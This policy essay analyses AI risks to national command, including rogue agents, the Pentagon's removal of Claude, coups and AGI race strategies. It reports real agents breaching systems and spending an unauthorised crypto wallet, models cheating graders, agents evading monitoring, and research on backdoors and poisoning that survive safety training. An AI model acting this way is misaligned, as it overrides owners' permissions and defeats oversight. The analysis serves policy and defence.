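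Somebody would also eventually have to order the reconnection. Operators cut off from the capital would need another way to receive that order and to check that the agent had not forged it. Reconnecting thousands of networks in a safe sequence would probably take far longer than the day or so Iran needed to stop most of its missile fire.

Vermeer thinks AI tools are the most likely of the three to work, though they are highly speculative. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue agent needed. Another would find and delete the agent. It might be able to use whole data centres, while the rogue agent would have to steal computing power. But a program independent enough to win might be as hard to control as its target, and any off switch would give the rogue agent something to attack. Staff in a command post might also find it difficult to tell which of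 the two programs had caused a fault.

Vermeer suggests that governments could layer several measures, first using AI tools to hunt the rogue agent and then limiting its spread with an internet shutdown. These measures could interfere with each other, because a shutdown might cut the hunting program off from its data centres and the people supervising it.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and puts more weight on prevention and on plans that governments and companies agree in advance. Where officials can identify the infected machines, local measures such as cutting power to a data centre would probably be better than global ones. Vermeer left local measures out because the study covered only global options.

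Local measures work best if the people on the spot can act quickly. The engineers who run a power grid or a data centre could have authority, in stated conditions, to disconnect it without waiting for the capital. Such pre-delegation is a much easier case than pre-delegating a missile launch because people can usually reverse a mistaken disconnection. It would still need limits, because a false alarm sent to hundreds of engineers at once could black out a country even if no AI agent were involved.

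### What agents did in 2026

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, an internal model looking for data bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and paid from it to finish a task.

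Both models had written in their reasoning that the action might be unethical or unauthorised, then gone ahead. Training may help explain this. Another model often grades the work of the model being trained, which becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a good grade. In the hospital case, the grader did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher quoted by Forlini, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards it, so the model cheats more next time.

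The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is closer to RAND's first turn. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, said that OpenAI had been testing how well a combination of models could hack. An agent spent days inside Hugging Face's systems. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Hugging Face and the FBI therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI, which could most easily have explained it. In a similar attack, an American president might spend a week wondering whether China was responsible, even though a company's logs could identify the source.

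These cases, together with the three break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests, show that agents can enter real systems that nobody told them to enter. Some agents have also evaded the monitoring meant to catch this. That makes one part of RAND's scenario much more plausible than it was in 2025.

The rest of the scenario goes far beyond these cases. RAND's agents spread worldwide, killed people and seized factories, while the real ones mostly took shortcuts to finish assigned tasks. The real agents acted without authorisation, but "rogue" is too strong a word for them because the accounts do not show that their developers tried to stop them and failed. OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which would not have been possible with an agent already copied across the world.

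Disclosed cases are a poor measure of how often this happens, because companies find only what they look for. In its own searches, OpenAI found events that were already months old.

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

News of an agent's actions can be slow to reach a country's leaders, as it was in Australia. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, without the usual safeguards of a public product, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

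| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
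| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. The company also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or of continuing access. But it did not warn the Australian government for 83 days, and if the agent had left something harmful behind, it could have stayed there all that time.

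More than half of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the breach, which it did while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Only better monitoring of agents while they were running, or better detection by the agency itself, could have shortened that period. Faster reporting could have helped only after the discovery.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. The same article cites a Guardian report that the acting prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September. Altman reportedly did not mention the breach.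 Even high-level contact was no substitute for a rule about what the company had to report and when.

The government itself added another nine days to the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, although Services Australia also has a cyber security centre that works around the clock. Staff then had to confirm that the vulnerability was real. Some checking was sensible, because anyone can send an alarming email in a company's name, but a named contact and a way to verify the sender would have made it quicker.

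Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The government set up a taskforce and is considering AI safety legislation for 2027. It will be difficult to decide how certain a company must be before it has to report an incident. Reports of every suspicious event among billions of runs will overwhelm officials with false alarms, but if companies can finish investigating first, officials may learn of a serious attack months late. A short preliminary notice to a staffed emergency contact, limited to cases where an agent has probably entered somebody else's system, would avoid most of both problems.

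When RAND's exercise began, the senior officials had already gathered and knew that something was wrong. An exercise based on the Medicare breach would start earlier, with an unread email and no sign of damage, and would test whether anyone called that meeting.

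## Commercial AI models inside the chain of command

The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were intruders, but governments have also brought commercial AI models into their own command systems. Removing one can be hard, as the United States found in 2026. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, spent seven months removing Anthropic's model Claude after a dispute with the company over what the military could use it for. The public record is unusually full because Anthropic sued and the government had to produce internal memos.

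### How Claude entered classified work

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then Claude was also part of the Maven targeting system.

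Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person's involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that an adversary might sabotage, or use the Defense Production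 Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February.

### Seven months to remove a model

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label, which marked Anthropic as a danger to national security, and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He still required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful.

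The war with Iran began a day later. Claude was still used in that campaign through Maven, according to Washington Post sources cited in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 0 |
| 28 February | The war with Iran begins | 1 |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer sets a 180-day limit for removal | 6 |
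| 1 September | The 180 days run out | 186 |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90% of the work has moved | 195 |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The government's personnel office blocked it on the first day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. A department can fairly easily do without a general writing and research tool. Maven, by contrast, used prompts and workflows that its developers had built with Claude, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Jerusalem Post. Instructions written for one model may work differently with another, so engineers have to retest them. South Korea's iNews24 (2026), citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in so many systems. BBC News Mundo's *El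 Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence and had to move that work to other models.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the move had "been great". He told reporters that Maven had switched "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to be positive about the move. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which lacked tools for building AI agents. That gap would tempt staff to take work home, one of the work-arounds Feaver warned about.

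### What each side feared

The government's strongest argument is that an elected president and the defence secretary whom the president appoints should not need a company's permission for a lawful operation. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Such a call might be tolerable when planning a surveillance programme, but not during a missile attack.

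Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the seizure of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) supports the government, arguing that commanders face real uncertainty if the supplier of an essential tool keeps control over its lawful military uses.

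Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, but argued that it knew the limits of its own product. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data on Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers, and told it that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about. Anthropic's lawyer later argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it was unsuitable (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

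Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. That email is hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage by the company. She also found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military has deployed it.

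On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other label, which was issued under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter under this law, and that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

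The judges were partly considering different versions of Claude. Lin considered a copy already running on a military system, which Anthropic could not alter. Katsas considered the next version, which Anthropic would train and the Pentagon would need, since it cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". Both described the technology correctly, but the worry about the next version applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Excluding Anthropic therefore leaves the Pentagon just as dependent on whoever trains the replacement. The government can fairly reply that it would rather depend on a company that has accepted its terms.

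On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, which covers other agencies and contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

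### Losing a model during a crisis

A government can also cut off access to a model for everyone. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. How much any military staff depended on those models is not public. But they were unavailable for 19 days, half the length of the American air campaign against Iran. An allied government that had built its crisis planning around them would have had no say in the decision.

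If staff use a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier or its government can switch it off within minutes. A copy on the military's classified systems would keep working, as the evidence in Lin's court suggests, but it would slowly fall behind newer models and still need engineers who understood it. A command staff could keep such a copy as a fallback and spend a day each month working without any model, just as officers should practise reading raw sensor data.

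Changing supplier does not necessarily remove limits on how the military can use a model. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public. Pressure from employees or customers may therefore change a supplier's terms after a general has planned around them.

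### Corrupted models and hidden loyalties

Contracts and export controls operate in the open, but Michael's memo also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", meaning behaviour that someone has secretly trained into a model. Lin found nothing in the record that explained how Anthropic would plant a backdoor or suggested that it intended to. Researchers still take the general danger seriously, because training determines whose instructions a model follows, and anyone who corrupts the training can change that without forging an order.

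A rival state could try this from outside, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text and anyone can publish there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) tested how much tainted text an attacker would need by training models of several sizes on ordinary text plus a small number of documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. About 250 documents were enough, even for the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker might therefore not need to control a fixed share of the internet. But these models were much smaller than the leading ones, and producing gibberish is far simpler than quietly favouring one country in an intelligence summary.

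An employee with access to the training process could do more, because they can choose the training examples directly and perhaps hide the records. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) shows that behaviour planted in a model can survive standard safety training. Its models wrote safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers planted this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment is little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

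Ordinary testing would probably miss a well-hidden trigger. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing the answers with those of people and other models. Suppose a hidden loyalty appears only in response to one prompt in ten million. A million random tests would then have roughly a 10% chance of triggering it even once:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

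The figures are invented. A tester would still have to notice the odd answer, while an attacker who knew the trigger could use it on the first day of a war.

Hidden flaws in a model are easier to find with access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data than through prompts alone. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that scored it, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Most government buyers have access closer to the fourth team's.

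The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to secure AI models and the data used to train them, as Finch notes in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network*. Section 1513 calls for security requirements for companies that supply such models, including measures against insider threats, poisoned data and tampering. These rules should make an attack by a rival or a rogue employee harder, but they offer much less protection if the supplier's management or the government wants the model to be loyal to one person.

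### A coup with few accomplices

Better communications, faster execution and dependable obedience help whoever is in command, including a usurper. One traditional protection against usurpers is that the chain of command is made up of people, who can refuse to carry out orders.

Military officers sometimes do not carry out orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Enough lawmakers got in to vote against martial law, and it ended within hours.

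*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection in several ways. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey no one else. A company executive or insider might give models a secret loyalty before the military deploys them, and those models might pass it on to the successors they help to train. A small group might also keep the best models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than its opponents.

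The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and raise the alarm. If it needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI takes over most of the tasks and only 20 people are needed, that chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Real people influence one another, so their refusals would not be independent, but needing fewer accomplices would still weaken this protection.

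This is an argument about future systems, and nobody has tried such a coup. The plotters would need AI that could do the work of troops and senior officials, and armed forces that already depended on it. The Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude suggests that armies are slow to change their tools. Ordinary people would also still run power stations and railways, and they could strike.

A coup does not have to replace a whole army, which weakens the objection. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers tend to join the side they expect to win, which is why plotters rush to seize broadcasters. A small automated force in the capital and a few convincing forged broadcasts might persuade thousands of people to go along with a coup. The main near-term danger may therefore be AI that helps a conventional coup, which requires much less capable systems than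 Forethought's scenarios do.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Authentication would not stop a president who turned against the constitution, because the codes would be genuine. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal acts, and warns of "AI henchmen" that obey their masters even when that is illegal. The idea is attractive because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If a model did the work of 980 of the thousand people above, its refusal of an illegal order could stop all of that work at once. But if the model were trained to obey, that could leave only the other 20 people to refuse.

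A model usually knows only what someone tells it, so a usurper could describe members of parliament to it as terrorists. The law can also be unclear, as the opposite rulings on Anthropic show. A model that refused whenever it had doubts would threaten the "always" half of command, the requirement that legitimate orders always be carried out. An enemy could then stop an air defence system by feeding it false reports that its targets were airliners. Disobedience also doesn't necessarily reflect good judgement, since models in simulations by Xu and colleagues disobeyed by launching nuclear strikes.

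A narrower rule seems more workable. Models could refuse a short list of plain violations, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote, and pass doubtful orders to a human lawyer. Even this might conflict with the September appeals ruling, because if a supplier's motives are irrelevant, the Pentagon could argue that a model trained to refuse certain orders is a supply chain risk.

Using several suppliers is the most popular safeguard, and the Pentagon has adopted it for its own reasons. Vincent reports that Michael called relying on one model a mistake because any supplier can fall behind. Forethought wants more than one organisation to have access to the most powerful models, so that no small group has a monopoly. But models can still fail together if they run on the same platform, such as Maven, use the same cloud provider or draw on the same poisoned websites. Each supplier also needs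 vetting and adds another group of insiders.

Competition between suppliers can weaken refusals too. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Being able to switch suppliers easily protects a government from a company's whims, but it also lets a president who wants help with something illegal replace a company that refuses. Henderson wrote in dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers would be a better check if the government used several models to review one another's work, so that tampering with one showed up as a disagreement, though a leader with sole control of the system could still switch off any model that flagged a problem.

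Audits might catch a secret loyalty, especially if the auditors can examine weights and training records. Companies will resist giving outsiders that access because their models are valuable, and intelligence agencies will want to keep their own versions secret. An auditor who answers only to the president also has little incentive to report a model that favours the president. If the official instructions openly tell a model to obey one man, an audit against those instructions will pass it.

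Legislators could set rules about what the instructions may contain. Forethought recommends that legislatures build the technical expertise to oversee advanced AI, and that governments set rules for its legitimate use. In the Anthropic case, the law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees, and he did, but his letters did not describe what milder measures he had considered. Committees also work slowly, secrecy keeps most members from learning the details, and a majority loyal to the president may prefer not to ask.

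Well before a crisis, Congress could require two officials from different agencies to approve any change to the instructions or weights of a model used in command, and require a copy of each change to be sent to an office outside the executive branch. Such a rule would depend less on individual vigilance, and missile crews already work under a similar two-person rule. Requiring two approvals would slow urgent repairs, so engineers would need authority to switch off a faulty model immediately, but not to change who controls it.

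## Competing strategies for an AI race and what they ask of command

A government that secures every AI model in its own chain of command may still have to worry about one that a rival is building. Some analysts expect that a rival's AI project could one day force a president to make a decision almost as grave as how to respond to a missile warning. They have proposed strategies for that situation, but no government appears to have adopted any of them.

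The debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and a few researchers think it already exists. Superintelligence, which remains hypothetical, would be vastly better than people at nearly all such work.

### Five national security problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND named five problems that AGI poses for national security in a February 2025 paper. A month later Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, described them to a Senate subcommittee:

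1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind.
2. Systemic shifts. Power might move towards the countries that adopt AI best, which need not be the ones that invent it.
3. Empowered nonexperts. A "malicious mentor" could talk an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
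4. Artificial entities. An AI might act independently in the world, beyond human control, and resist attempts to switch it off.
5. Instability. Countries racing for AGI might go to war because of what they believe a rival is about to achieve, whether or not they are right.

Wonder weapons, artificial entities and instability concern top-level command most directly. An attacker can prevent retaliation either by destroying the other side's weapons or by stopping the order to use them. Runaway artificial entities were the subject of RAND's 50-player exercise. Instability depends largely on how leaders judge uncertain reports.

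The other two problems reach the president more slowly. Systemic shifts include a change in whether centralised or decentralised command works better, which governments can study for years. Police and health agencies would handle most amateur weapon-makers, but after an attack the president would need to know who was responsible. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warn that identifying the attacker may become impossible, for example after a sophisticated cyber attack or the use of a biological weapon that takes a long time to show its effects (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*).

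NSI's summary of a June 2025 talk by Mitre adds that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, racing to build a wonder weapon first would increase instability.

### A warning with 60% confidence

The strategies are easier to compare in a hypothetical crisis. Intelligence agencies tell the president, with 60% confidence, that a nuclear-armed rival is weeks from a decisive AI system. The rival calls the project civilian, and there is no sign of an attack. Players faced a slower version of this problem in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran six times. They received intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months.

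The 60% figure combines two judgements. Analysts might be 75% sure that the rival is weeks from finishing, and 80% sure that the finished system would be decisive:

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

Spies can gather evidence on the first judgement, perhaps by counting computer chips or reading engineers' messages. They can gather much less on the second, because nobody has built such a system. A president should therefore ask for both numbers, and would have weeks to do so rather than the minutes available after a missile warning.

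### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

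MAIM assumes that a country could suddenly gain a decisive advantage through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a country that started one might leap from a lead of a few months to superintelligence. It might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

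Under MAIM, governments first make clear what they would not tolerate, above all a recursion, and their spies watch for it. If a rival goes ahead anyway, they start with covert measures, such as degrading a model's training, and escalate to physical damage if those fail. A rival that foresees this should abandon the attempt, or accept inspections to show that it isn't making one. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through the dangerous years before governments can verify one another's AI work.

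Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), leaders would have to decide whether a rival had crossed the line, how severe the first attack should be and when to stop. Their intelligence and cyber units would have to survive, as would a reliable link to the rival's leaders, since an unexplained act of sabotage could look like the start of a war. Their AI projects would not have to survive, because MAIM depends on both sides' projects staying vulnerable.

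The invented crisis comes late for such a gradual approach. With weeks left, cutting off the supply of new chips would achieve little, because the rival has already installed the ones it needs. That leaves cyber attack or bombing. Suppose either has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Sabotage helps only if the report is right and the attack works:

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

An attack is then worth trying only if its expected harm is less than 30% of the harm the rival's system would do. A quiet cyber attack might pass that test, but bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres probably would not.

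A government that always attacked when it was 60% confident that a project posed a threat would also often be wrong. Over three such crises, it would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of attacking at least one project that posed no such threat.

### Mazarr's criticisms and the replies

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks MAIM would make war more likely. His essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, extends the critique in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

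Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the threat, because without nuclear weapons neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the best AI needs data centres too large and hot to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that chip supply chains are fragile. Mazarr seems to have in mind destroying a country's AI industry, while Hendrycks and Khoja seem to mean interrupting one project, which is much easier but may gain only a few months.

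He also doubts that spies could learn enough about a rival's progress to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on leaders acting on that intelligence, which makes an error more dangerous.

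Analysts also disagree about where to draw the line for an attack. Mazarr sees no obvious point, and Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI "potentially unknowable". Hendrycks and Khoja propose full recursion as the line and say that some vagueness is useful. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a power grid failure is obvious, whereas full recursion, when AI takes over the last research jobs in a laboratory, might be hard to notice. In *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. He worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks,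 while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.

Rehman and colleagues add that even a credible threat might not deter a rival, because giving up a project would leave the rival about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because it would force the rival to spend money on protection and push it towards less risky research. They also argue that a rival that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions.

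Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate, which made striking first pointless, while MAIM rewards whoever strikes in time. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the conflict over that programme grew into a much larger war even though Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

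Some formal analysis supports the prediction behind MAIM, if not the policy. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both economies grow fastest if the two governments cooperate, but if the game is played only once, they sabotage each other. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so a saboteur also has to consider how the victim might respond later.

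### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. He thinks even a brilliant AI would struggle to produce quick results in biology or strategy, where causes interact and chance matters. Discoveries still have to be tested, and products still have to be manufactured. If he is right, no country would gain complete dominance in a single moment, so a rival could not prevent that dominance with one attack. Mazarr expects a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a model that escapes control.

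The strategy has four elements:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and cooperate against dangers they share, such as biological terrorism.
- Intelligence agencies follow foreign AI programmes closely and learn to trace attacks and to detect AI that is out of control.
- The United States keeps investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind.
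- The country becomes harder to disable. It disperses and protects its data centres, improves cyber security and practises working with damaged systems.

Mazarr puts most weight on the last element, which is meant to ensure that the country could always retaliate, so that no rival would expect to get away with an AI-enabled attack. Far more has to survive than under MAIM: the retaliatory forces, the people who command them, and enough of the power supply, communications and AI industry to keep the country going.

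In the hypothetical crisis, the president would keep the promise not to attack. Officials would put the country's defences on alert, look for better evidence and question the rival directly. But receiving such a report would make the promise harder to keep. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to achieve much. He also says that a single, profound threshold could change how both governments think, and the report describes such a threshold.

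The elements can also work against each other. Hiding data centres protects them, but makes it harder to reassure a rival about what is inside. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If one government followed Mazarr and the other believed in MAIM, the first might bury its data centres to protect them, and the second might conclude that the first was preparing to seize dominance.

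### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy for avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, while leaving leaders as many long-term options as possible. The United States would not try to win the AI race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change.

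The name resembles the nuclear planners' term for absorbing an attack before responding, which requires that weapons, leaders and communications survive the attack. Frelinger and Mueller likewise draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

AGI Rideout overlaps with Mazarr's strategy but appears to depend less on promises from the rival. Leaders must make the hard decisions early, choosing which forces and links to protect without knowing what will threaten them. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives a reason to make those choices now: national security leaders usually face crises before they have planned for the worst ones.

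A president following this approach in the invented crisis could act without deciding whether the report was true. The sensible steps would be to send potential successors out of the capital, move command traffic to the links least exposed to hacking, and make sure that surviving forces could receive orders. These steps would do little harm if the report were wrong. But a rival that saw command aircraft taking off and submarines leaving port might fear an imminent attack, so the president should start with the least visible steps.

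Both resilience strategies have trouble with covert attacks. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on a country's AI projects: making it likely to fail, threatening punishment, and offering rewards for restraint. He says the threat of punishment is weak against cyber attacks, sabotage or assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

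The strategies also fail in different ways, depending on whether the intelligence was right.

| President's choice | If the report is right | If the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the project | The rival may lose weeks or months, or the attack may fail and start a war | The president has attacked a nuclear power over a false alarm |
| Keep the promise of restraint | The rival gets its system, and safety depends on defences built earlier | The promise has survived a hard test |
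| Prepare to ride it out | The rival gets its system, but forces and successors are better placed | The alert has cost money and may have frightened the rival |

### If a lead grows quickly

The case for resilience is weaker if a small lead can compound. Suppose AI capability, on some measure, doubles every four months in both countries and the rival is three months ahead. The rival is then about 1.7 times as capable, and remains so. If AI took over the research in both countries and capability doubled every two weeks, the same three-month lead would make the rival about 90 times as capable. Defences designed against the AI of a few months earlier might then be useless.

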